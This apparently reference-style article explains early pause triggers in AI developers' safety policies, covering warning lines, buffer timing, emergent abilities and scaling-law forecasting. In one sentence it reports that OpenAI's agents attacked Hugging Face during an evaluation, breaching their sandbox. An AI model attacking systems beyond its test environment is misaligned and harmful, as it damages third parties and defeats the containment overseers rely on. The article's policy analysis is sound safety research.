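# Forecasting AI capability gains as a condition for early pause triggers

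## What an early pause trigger is and what it needs from forecasts

An early pause trigger is a rule that obliges an AI developer to halt or restrict a model's training, internal use, or public release before the model gains a dangerous ability. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic give each new generation of large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, more computation and better algorithms, and the new models show abilities that no engineer programmed. Most of these abilities are welcome, but some, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, could cause great harm. Since 2023, developers have published policies on what they will do when a model acquires a dangerous ability. Whether a pause trigger in such a policy can work depends on how far ahead anyone can forecast the ability.

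### The if-then commitment

The policies share a form, the if-then commitment. If a model has a stated ability, the developer must have stated protections in place, and it delays release or further development until it does. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from the Carnegie Endowment, uses weapons advice as its example. The "if" is a model that can coach a malicious amateur to a substantial chance (more than 10 percent, say) of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The amateur has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only where determined users reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that cannot do both should not keep the model.

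The ability in the "if" is defined by a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires new safeguards or a pause. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, compares this kind of threshold with limits on training compute and on risk. Training compute is easy to measure but a poor proxy for danger, because better algorithms can put a harmful ability into a smaller model. A limit on risk, such as the probability of a given number of deaths, addresses the danger most directly, but the historical data needed to estimate it do not exist. Most developers chose ability, which tracks danger better than compute does and is easier to assess than risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies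 with published policies. Nine of them set capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions for halting development.

Part of the appeal of pause triggers is political. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR argued that people who fear AI and people who think the fear is premature could support the same commitment, because it restrains a developer only if the dangerous ability appears. Someone who expects it never to appear is agreeing to little more than a programme of tests. But the commitments are mostly voluntary, and developers can rewrite them. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it presented its safety roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments.

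### Why the trigger has to fire below the threshold

Help with cyberattacks is one of the dangers these policies most often cover. Suppose a developer sets its capability threshold at a model that can break into a well-defended network from start to finish without human help, and promises to pause when a test shows that a model can do this.

By the time a capability test returns a result, the model already exists. Its weights are on the developer's servers, and a thief who copies them can remove the training that made the model refuse harmful requests. Staff may have used the model for weeks. The test is also a hazard, since the direct way to learn whether a model can attack networks is to let it try. OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, and the company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had learned not to rely solely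 on sandboxing (running a model in an isolated computing environment) to contain highly capable models.

Protections also take time to build. For a model that could help with bioweapons, METR wanted strong security against theft in place before the developer builds the model. OpenAI's policy requires robust safeguards before release for an ability at its "High" level, and during development for one at its "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans a release. A trigger that applies only to finished models therefore comes too late for the Critical level.

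If a developer promises to pause once a model is proven to have crossed a threshold, the pause can come a whole model generation late. Anthropic found that its models had clearly approached some of its thresholds but was unsure whether they had passed them. In biology, the models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but the passes don't establish that it is high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are out before such studies finish. OpenAI did not wait for proof in August 2026, when it paused some work on its Astra model because it could not "rule out" Critical cyber ability, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical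 capabilities*, the company still called its evidence preliminary.

That was caution at the threshold itself. A planned early trigger uses a lower mark, the warning line: a level of ability below the capability threshold at which the developer must act. In the cyber case it might be a model that can carry out single steps of an intrusion in a practice network but cannot yet chain them together. The distance between the warning line and the capability threshold is the buffer. A developer can state it in points on a test, in months of expected progress, or as a multiple of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. (A developer who doubles the efficiency of its training and buys no new chips has doubled its effective compute.)

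The buffer exists to prevent overshoot, in which a model passes the capability threshold before the pause takes effect. Anthropic's 2023 policy, as quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, gave three reasons to expect overshoot: developers train models in discrete sizes, testing a model in mid-training takes effort, and serious tests are slow. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to trigger at slightly lower levels of ability than the ones it feared, with a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute and a sixfold buffer. Google DeepMind likewise promised "early warning evaluations" to provide a safety buffer. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers behind the frontier, lists "pre-hazard" and hazardous thresholds separately, and the research group Forethought made the same distinction for AI that speeds up AI research. Its *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From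 AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) recommends measuring early warning signs now and pausing when they appear, unless the protections are ready.

### Two kinds of trigger

A detection trigger fires when a test shows that a model has passed the warning line. It responds to something that has already happened, and the developer uses foresight to set the line beforehand.

A forecast trigger fires when a model is forecast to pass the capability threshold before the next test. Strictly, the forecast has to extend slightly past that test, to when a pause following it could take effect. OpenAI's first policy, of December 2023, included a version of this trigger, which committed the company to hardened security and a hold on release if its models "reach (or are forecasted to reach)" the High level. METR (2024) described the procedure in more detail in an example protocol for testing how well models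 act on their own. The developer measures a model's score, raises it to allow for further scaling and for better prompting or fine-tuning, and compares the raised score with the threshold for whatever it wants to do next. METR gave one cautious reading of its scale, under which, if a model can do only tasks that take a person less than an hour, keeping it, using it, or building a successor with up to four times the effective compute is unlikely to carry more than a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe.

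The advantage of the forecast trigger is that a developer can apply it before a training run starts. Detection requires at least a partly trained model, and a large enough run can cross the whole buffer between two tests.

### The timing condition

How big must the buffer be? Two durations matter. The check interval is the time, or the growth in effective compute, between two rounds of tests for dangerous abilities. The response time runs from the start of a round of tests to the moment a pause or safeguard takes effect, so it includes the testing, the argument over the results and the work of stopping. A detection trigger is in time if

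B ≥ g × (C + R) + u

where B is the buffer, g the fastest rate at which the model's score might grow, C the check interval, R the response time, and u the amount by which tests understate the model's real ability. In words: the buffer must be at least the growth rate times the check interval plus the response time, plus the understatement. The formula is this reference's own simplification and comes from no developer's policy.

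The minimum buffer between the warning line and the threshold follows from the worst case. A model scores just under the warning line in one round of tests, so nothing happens. The next round starts C later and shows that the model is over the line, and the pause takes effect R after that. Over that whole period the score rises at a rate of up to g, and the model's real ability may have been as much as u above its score at the start. If the buffer is smaller than g(C + R) + u, the model can be over the threshold when work stops.

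The example below uses METR's 2024 scale, which sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person. Each level covers tasks four times as long as those in the level below, and a model's score is the sum of its success rates across the levels. A score of 5 corresponds to tasks of about 17 hours. The example's numbers are invented, with the capability threshold set at 5 and an understatement of half a level.

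| | Slow growth | Fast growth | Fast growth, quicker checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per month (levels) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Check interval (months) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Response time (months) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Buffer needed (levels) | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Warning line | 3.5 (about 2 hours) | 1.5 (8 minutes) | 3.3 (about 1.6 hours) |

When growth triples and nothing else changes, the warning line drops to eight-minute tasks, so any useful model would set it off. METR worried about this from the start, because tests have to catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms, and in 2023 nobody could promise both. The practical remedy, shown in the last column, is to test more often and act faster. A developer can also stop training while it runs the tests, which removes most of the response time from the formula but leaves hardware idle.

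The quantities on the right-hand side are all hard to estimate. METR designed its protocol so that a small team could finish it in about a month, for a few million dollars, and that month is only the first part of the response time. Tests can understate a model's capability because a model that fails may pass after different prompting, further fine-tuning or the addition of tools. METR judges whether testers have tried hard enough by asking if another team could "rapidly and predictably" do better. Results can also vary widely by chance between runs of the same model on the same task, so METR advises testing until the whole confidence interval lies below the threshold, or else treating the model as over it.

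Growth is the hardest to set in advance. OpenAI recently published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one bend to the data and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If a dangerous ability had sped up in proportion, a buffer based on the older rate would have covered only a seventh of the growth it needed to. But log-perplexity doesn't test any dangerous ability, so the two may not have sped up together. As Kaplan (2026) noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it also doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as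 writing code and solving science problems.

### Whether, when and how steeply

Arguments over whether AI abilities are "predictable" often confuse three questions: whether an ability will appear, when it will appear, and how quickly it will improve once it does. A forecaster can answer one of these well and another badly.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that he expects further "transformative capabilities" as log-perplexity falls from a little under 0.8, the level of recent models, to about 0.68 to 0.70. He also wrote that he does not know what those capabilities will be, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. Capabilities can also rise steeply. By OpenAI's own account, it had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and solutions began to arrive one after another when it moved to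 a model at about 0.76. A pause trigger has to work even when capabilities rise this suddenly.

A detection trigger needs only a limit on the steepest rise, the g in the formula. It works the same whether the ability arrives in 2027 or 2040, and if the ability never arrives, the developer has only run some unnecessary tests. But the limit has to hold over the whole range between the warning line and the threshold, including the part no model has reached yet. Some researchers think certain abilities stay near chance level in smaller models and then appear abruptly in larger ones. If a dangerous ability behaves this way, its past growth can't be used to set the limit, because the score barely changes before it jumps.

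The developer must also have thought of the danger and have a test for it. According to the forum post *Responsible scaling policy TLDR*, a developer gets "plenty of warning" only if it can think of all the major categories of risk, define simple tasks that give very early signs of each, and get the model to make a genuine best effort on those tasks. All three are large assumptions.

A forecast trigger needs answers to all three questions, but only for a short window, equal to the check interval plus the response time. The forecaster has to say whether the next training run, or the next few months of work, could push the model past the threshold, but doesn't have to predict the year when AI will be able to bring down a power grid. Overestimating capability gains stops work unnecessarily, while underestimating them lets the model cross the threshold, and a developer without a detection trigger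 as a backup discovers the mistake only once the model is finished.

If a forecaster always assumes the steepest credible growth, a forecast-based trigger will call a pause at the same score as a fixed warning line, because the arithmetic is identical. Forecasting allows more work before a pause only when the forecaster assumes slower growth than the worst case, and the evidence for that assumption has to be good enough to justify the risk.

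Neither kind of trigger helps with dangers that nobody has thought of, because there is no identified ability to test or forecast. Pachocki proposes limiting the general measure instead. Developers would agree on a level of log-perplexity, together with other measurements, and commit not to go past it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone. OpenAI's leaders took up the idea on November 30, as A News reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), and said the first threshold should focus on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. Such a limit can take effect even if nobody has foreseen the danger. Pachocki concedes that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about.

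## Choosing a measure that moves before the dangerous ability appears

To set a warning line, a developer first has to pick a test whose score rises well before the dangerous ability appears. If the score stays at chance level, the level a model would reach by guessing, and then jumps, no line will give useful warning. Since 2022, researchers have argued over whether language models really gain abilities this suddenly or whether the jumps come from how the tests are scored.

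### The reports of sudden abilities

Researchers can forecast a language model's loss, the error in its predictions of the next piece of text, quite accurately from its size, data and training compute. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) warned that individual abilities are harder to forecast. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the model's weights) added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 percent of the time. The 13-billion version was correct 8 percent of the time, and the 175-billion version 80 percent. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on 57 subjects. Every version below 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent, where guessing would score 25, and the 280-billion version scored 60.

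"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models," a 2022 paper written mostly by Anthropic researchers, compares forecasting a model's abilities to forecasting the weather. A season's average temperature is easier to predict than the temperature on a given day because the average smooths out daily variation. Similarly, loss averages over everything a model has learned, so it is easier to predict than performance on any one task. The paper's examples of abilities that appeared suddenly were harmless, but it notes that a harmful ability could also appear without having shown up in any smaller model the developer had tested.

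*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of these cases. It defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. On a graph, the score stays near chance up to some scale and then climbs well above it. That scale varied greatly from case to case.

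| Ability | Model family | Parameters at which it appeared | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining from written-out steps when adding 8-digit numbers | LaMDA (Google) | 40 million | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
| Answering questions that invite common misconceptions | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
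| Judging whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last row shows how a flat score can mislead anyone writing a pause trigger. GPT-3 scored at chance on that task even at its largest size. Its developers suspected the model's design or training objective, and suggested building a model of comparable size that reads text in both directions. Google then trained PaLM, which had the same general design but was bigger, and its largest version could do the task. GPT-3 had failed because it was too small, rather than because of a limit in its design.

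The scale at which an ability appears also varies with how a model is trained. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance where LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on tasks phrased as instructions, at first worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only those near 100 billion. Another group soon used it to improve a model with 11 billion. A developer that sees no gain from a new technique on a small model could be badly wrong to conclude that the technique is safe to use on a large one.

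### How steady progress can look like a jump

Wei and colleagues had noticed that scoring might partly explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly. A test that gives credit only for perfect answers can hide small improvements until they add up. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) presents a mathematical model of this explanation and tests it.

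Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a digit. Assume that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with c positive and α negative

The probability that the model gets a single token right is then

p = e^(−loss(N))

which also rises smoothly. Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long and the test gives one point if every token is right and nothing otherwise. If the model's errors on different tokens are independent, the expected score is

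score = p^L

Independence is not literally true, as the authors say, but the curve it gives looks much like the published ones. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right (p¹⁰) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

The left and middle columns change at an even pace. The right column hardly changes at first and then rises sharply. Going from 0.6 to 0.7 adds about 2 percentage points to the score, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 24.

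Small tests make the jump look even sharper. At p = 0.6 the model gets about one question in 165 completely right, so on a test of 100 questions it is more likely than not to score zero, and a reader would conclude that the ability is absent. Gaps between model sizes also make the jump look sharper. The GPT-3 family that Schaeffer and colleagues studied had four sizes, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the whole climb could happen between two points on the graph.

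"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests in three ways whether abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how they are scored. The first test scored the same GPT-3 answers twice on two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. The ability appeared suddenly in the largest model when answers had to match exactly, but it improved steadily with model size when scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be changed, added or deleted to correct an answer. With more test questions, even the smallest models got more answers exactly right than chance would predict.

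The second test was a survey of BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that was the source of many of the reported jumps. Jumps that came from the models themselves should appear under most reasonable scoring methods, but these appeared under at most 5 of the 39. Exact match and multiple-choice grading accounted for more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that Wei had marked by hand. For LaMDA, whose outputs were public, the jumps under multiple-choice grading disappeared when the team switched to the Brier score, which uses the probability a model gives to each option.

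For its third test, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined vision models, where nobody had reported sudden jumps in ability. When small networks were trained to compress and rebuild photographs, their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the metric instead counted only the images whose error was below a cutoff, the networks seemed to gain the skill all at once. Models that classified handwritten characters also seemed to improve suddenly when the test required them to get several in a row right.

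The third experiment proves that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model. The evidence on that point comes from the arithmetic tasks and from LaMDA. The team could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, three of the models behind the original claims. The preprint said that emergent abilities "are created by" the researcher's metric, while the published version said that the metric can explain them and that some jumps might be genuine. Schaeffer was blunter in an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI: "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

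### When the harm itself is all-or-nothing

Even where the mirage explanation is right, it's less reassuring than it sounds. In his 2023 essay *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compared a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump rises a little every week, but the chance of clearing the hurdle stays close to zero for a long time and then rises quickly. That sudden change is real, even though measuring height would show steady progress.

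Barak argued that many real tasks work like the hurdle, especially those that need long reasoning, because one wrong step can ruin everything after it. Breaking into a computer network is one such task, since an intruder who completes nine of ten steps has not got in. For an attack that a model carries out alone, p^L is a reasonable first description of the danger, and the harm comes in the steep part of the curve. If a skilled person helps, they can supply the step that the model gets wrong, so the danger begins earlier and rises more gradually.

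What Schaeffer and colleagues offer a developer is something to measure earlier. The timing condition shows how much that is worth. Suppose that a break-in takes ten steps, that a model's reliability on each step improves by 0.1 a year, and that the developer sets its capability threshold at a 60 percent chance of a complete break-in. Let the check interval and response time add up to five months. (The numbers are invented, and the example ignores the understatement u.)

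Suppose a developer counts only complete break-ins. In the year that per-step reliability went from 0.6 to 0.7, it saw the success rate rise by about 2 points, so it sets a buffer of 1 point, with a warning line at 59 percent. Near the threshold the success rate climbs much faster, and the model crosses the buffer in about five days. A developer that measures per-step reliability sees the same growth of 0.1 every year. It needs a buffer of about 0.04, which puts the warning line at 0.91. Complete break-ins succeed 38 percent of the time at that point, and the developer has the five months it needs.

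### Knowing what to measure before the jump

The example depends on knowing that a break-in has ten steps. In arithmetic, researchers can see how long the answer is. Barak also argued that for most complex tasks, nobody knows how to split them into parts that improve predictably, and that people often work out the parts only after a model has solved the task. He concluded that even if researchers could perfectly forecast a model's loss, they might not know which tasks it could do that a model with a tenth of its training compute could not.

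Getting the number of steps wrong has a large effect on the forecast. If a model completes each step 90 percent of the time, it finishes a ten-step task 35 percent of the time, a twenty-step task 12 percent of the time and a fifty-step task about 0.5 percent of the time. A developer that believes an attack takes fifty steps when a clever attacker needs only ten would think it had years left.

Wei and colleagues measured cross-entropy loss as well as the usual scores on six of the emergent BIG-Bench tasks. This loss depends on the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. It improved among small models while their scores were still at chance, but Wei and colleagues could not use this early sign to predict the scale at which the scores would take off. To forecast a dangerous ability from a smoothly improving measure, forecasters also need to know what value of the measure corresponds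 to that ability.

A developer with a family of models can estimate the point at which an ability will appear by measuring the smooth quantity and performance on the whole task in each model, fitting the relation between them, and extending it. This works if some of the models can already do the whole task occasionally. For an ability that no model has yet shown, the developer has to borrow the relation from another task and hope that it carries over. The preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports success at forecasting when small models will acquire induction heads, an internal mechanism for copying patterns. But researchers already knew what precedes that mechanism, and according to the preprint, most of the capabilities people worry about have no known antecedent.

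### Jumps that survive better measurement

A harder objection to the mirage explanation is that some jumps remain under continuous measures, which can register small improvements. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss had the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese equivalent and two sets of maths word problems), every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2.

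The team then rescored the two exam tests with continuous measures. The probability that a model gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached 2.2. The Brier score improved before that because the models became less overconfident, though they had learned nothing about the answers. The score adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth, and lower is better. On a four-option question, a model that gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75, and a model that is confident and often wrong does worse. As the overconfident model learns to spread its probabilities evenly, its score falls towards 0.75, which looks like progress on a graph. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to make LaMDA's jumps disappear, so part of that smoothness may have come from the same effect.

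Du and colleagues found that scores climbed gradually once loss fell below the critical value. This is much better for a pause trigger than a sudden leap to mastery, since a developer that tests often enough could set a warning threshold just above chance and still have time to respond. However, the developer would not know in advance at what loss the climb would begin. The critical value of 2.2 also applies only to the models they studied, because loss depends on the training text and how the developer splits it into tokens.

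Sharper changes occur within single training runs. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Olsson and colleagues on 34 models. In every model with more than one layer, the ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later parts rose abruptly after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The improvement in prediction from using earlier text went from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, a unit of log-probability. This is a continuous measure, so the jump was not produced by a pass mark.

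*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Pythia, a public set of small models with saved copies from throughout their training. The paper tracks the probability that a model gave to the right next token on simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence. This probability stayed very small, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention, the part of the network that determines which earlier words matter. The evidence is limited to tiny models and tasks with one-token answers. Probability is also a poor scale near zero, where a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand would still look very small. A log-probability would show that rise clearly.

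Their other result is more awkward for forecasters. They trained ten models of each size, differing only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. The ability appeared at a different point in each run, and in some runs of the smaller models it never appeared. Larger models acquired it earlier on average, and at 160 million parameters and above all ten acquired it.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) disagreed with both camps and explained sudden gains in ability mainly by luck in training. The researchers trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that could not, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but the most common result switched suddenly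 from failure to success, and a researcher who trains one model per size will usually see that sudden switch. The models still fell into two groups when the researchers scored answers by loss instead of exact match.

The researchers also tested larger models. They wiped the final attention layer and output layer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, then trained the whole network further, 80 times for each mixture of news text and exam questions. With 10 percent exam questions, some runs of the 500-million-parameter model scored near zero and the rest scored at chance or better. Much of the difference between the two groups was whether a run had learned to answer in multiple-choice format. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored at about chance or better in every run. Wiping the last layers and training further takes less compute than training a model from scratch, but only approximates it. Nobody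 has repeated a frontier training run dozens of times to see whether the same thing happens.

If chance affects whether a model learns a dangerous task, a smaller model's failure is weak evidence that a larger one will fail. A developer usually trains one model at each size, and that model may have been unlucky. Its successor could do the task because the odds of learning it improved slightly, and a forecast based on the first model's score would not have predicted this. Repeating small training runs with different random seeds gives a developer some idea of the odds.

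Grokking is the most extreme case of a late jump. Power and colleagues trained small networks on algebra puzzles such as division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The networks soon got every training example right but still failed on new ones. Much later in training, accuracy on new examples rose from chance to nearly perfect. The training score could not be used to predict this jump because it was already perfect. Large language models train on far more text than they can memorise, so they don't usually reach a perfect training score overall, but Du and colleagues suggest that a model could already fit some patterns, such as addition, while still learning the rest. In Barak's experiments with a simple logic task, both the error and the loss dropped abruptly, and only the network's internal weights showed gradual progress beforehand.

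According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the inner workings of models, the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in ability, but others persist in continuous measures and in the models' internals. It is still unclear which jumps reflect a real change of mechanism. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers disagree on how unpredictable the jumps are and cannot yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. For a pause trigger, it is reasonable to assume that many abilities have a smooth early measure, but that a developer can't count on having found it for any particular one.

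### Four ways to score a warning test

A textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), recommends some checks before calling a jump in ability real: use a continuous score where possible, report easy and hard questions separately, vary the prompts, and remove worked examples from them. These checks also suit a developer choosing a warning test. The developer could instead test the whole dangerous task many times, but if a model succeeds 0.6 percent of the time, a tester needs about 500 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one success. That many attempts is easy for addition but close to impossible for a task that takes a model hours, so most developers will need a score that gives partial credit.

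Partial credit, such as edit distance, is the simplest choice. It works well when every part of the answer matters about equally, but in a test of weapons advice the parts don't. A model can earn most of the marks from textbook chemistry and still fail at the one stage that defeats amateurs, so the score rises early, sets off alarms, and is then a poor measure of ability at that stage. Partial credit also seldom starts from zero. For example, a model that fills in random digits gets about one in ten right.

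Counting the steps a model completes, as cyber ranges (practice networks for testing attacks) do, is closer to the harm, but the average can hide a bottleneck. In a ten-step attack, a model that succeeds 99 percent of the time on nine steps and 10 percent of the time on the last averages 90 percent but completes the attack only 9 percent of the time. If the next model also succeeds 99 percent of the time on the last step, the average rises by 9 points and the rate of completed attacks rises to 90 percent. Testers can guard against this by reporting each step separately and by starting the model partway through, so that a failure at step three doesn't hide what it could do at step eight. They also have to watch for models that find a route nobody listed.

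Log-probabilities tend to move earliest. A developer can read them from its own models even when the models never produce the right answer. This requires a known right answer to compare with, so the measure suits factual questions but not attacks that could succeed in a hundred ways. Log-probabilities can also improve for reasons unrelated to the ability, as the Brier score did, and a large rise may leave a model far from having the ability. A model whose chance of giving the right answer rises from one in a million to one in a thousand is still almost always wrong.

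The last option is task length, which METR's 2024 scale uses. Testers give a model tasks that take human experts different amounts of time and record the longest ones it can complete. The score starts to rise as soon as a model can do the shortest tasks, long before it can do the dangerous one. However, time is only a proxy for difficulty, and a dangerous step that takes an expert ten minutes may be harder for a model than a routine job that takes a week.

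The length of tasks a model can complete may also grow faster over time without any sudden change in the model. If each step succeeds with probability p, a model completes half of its attempts at a task of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is about 7 steps at p = 0.9, 14 at 0.95 and 69 at 0.99. Each time the error rate halves, the length roughly doubles. A developer that extends a straight line through past task lengths will therefore underestimate future ones, and one that plots them on a scale of doublings, or of fourfold levels as METR does, is more likely to see a steady trend. This calculation assumes that a mistake ends the attempt. A model that learns to notice and repair its own mistakes can complete much longer tasks than its error rate per step suggests.

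## Forecasting a larger model's scores from smaller training runs

A developer with a measure that changes early still has to predict the next model's score on it. The cheapest evidence comes from small models. Developers can usually afford to train a very large model only once, so they first train many small ones to work out what model size and amount of data will make the best use of the budget. Forecasters can use the same small runs for a forecast trigger by predicting the large model's loss from its training compute, then converting that loss into a test score. Loss is much easier to predict than the score.

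### The power law for loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. As long as the model and its data grew together, loss fell along a smooth curve over eight orders of magnitude of compute. The curve is a power law, the simplest form of scaling law:

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.05

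Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant that the team fitted at 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop-days. (A petaflop-day is a day's work for a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second.)

GPT-3 makes a convenient example. It took about 87,000 petaflop-hours to train, according to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which is about 3,600 petaflop-days. The formula gives these losses for GPT-3 and for smaller and larger runs:

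| Compute, relative to GPT-3 | Petaflop-days | Predicted loss | Typical probability given to the right next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 3.6 | 2.49 | 8% |
| 1/100 | 36 | 2.22 | 11% |
| 1/10 | 363 | 1.98 | 14% |
| 1 | 3,625 | 1.76 | 17% |
| 10 | 36,250 | 1.57 | 21% |

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. The exponent of 0.05 is not specific to this data set, since nearly every study that fits a law of this form gets about the same value. But the constant C₀, like the loss itself, depends on how the developer splits text into tokens.

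Because the exponent is so small, a small error in forecasting loss corresponds to a large error in compute. A 1 percent error in loss means a 22 percent error in compute, and a 9 percent error means an error of a factor of six, which is the entire buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy.

Kaplan's formula cannot hold forever, because it would eventually take the loss to zero, and nobody can predict every word that a person will write. Later formulas therefore add a floor:

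L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L∞ is the loss that remains however much compute the developer uses. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the scaling law as a local empirical model because its slope can differ between ranges of compute.

The floor makes long forecasts uncertain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three small runs at 1, 10 and 100 units of compute give losses of 3.00, 2.67 and 2.38. A pure power law with an exponent of 0.05 fits all three, and a curve with a floor of 1.0 and an exponent of 0.08 fits them to within about 0.01. An engineer could not tell from these data which curve is right. At 100,000 units, a thousand times the compute of the largest run, the pure law gives 1.69 and the curve with the floor gives 1.80. That gap is equivalent to a factor of about 3.5 in compute, nearly as much as the fourfold growth that Anthropic's policy allowed between tests.

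In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked the predictions on models with up to 268 million. The predictions held over about an order of magnitude. When the team extrapolated several independent fits further, each based on 128 runs, the fits agreed near the data but then diverged because their estimates of the floor differed so much.

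They also found that small models give misleading results when their training settings are poorly chosen. Engineers choose settings such as the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step) before a run starts, and small models are much more sensitive to that choice than large ones. At 4 million parameters, about 8 percent of the settings the team tried came close to the best loss, against 28 percent at 134 million. With four settings per model size, the team could see no scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Such a search is feasible because one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as about a thousand runs at 34 million, but few teams do it.

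### A better recipe for the same compute

A scaling law describes the training recipe that produced its data. DeepMind showed in 2022 how much the recipe matters. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice. For example, Gopher had 60 percent more parameters than GPT-3, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

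Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, varied size and data separately, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited training. Since compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the formula gives the best split of any budget. The team's answer was to grow the model and the data at the same rate. Kaplan's team had used one learning-rate schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be, and most of its models were very small.

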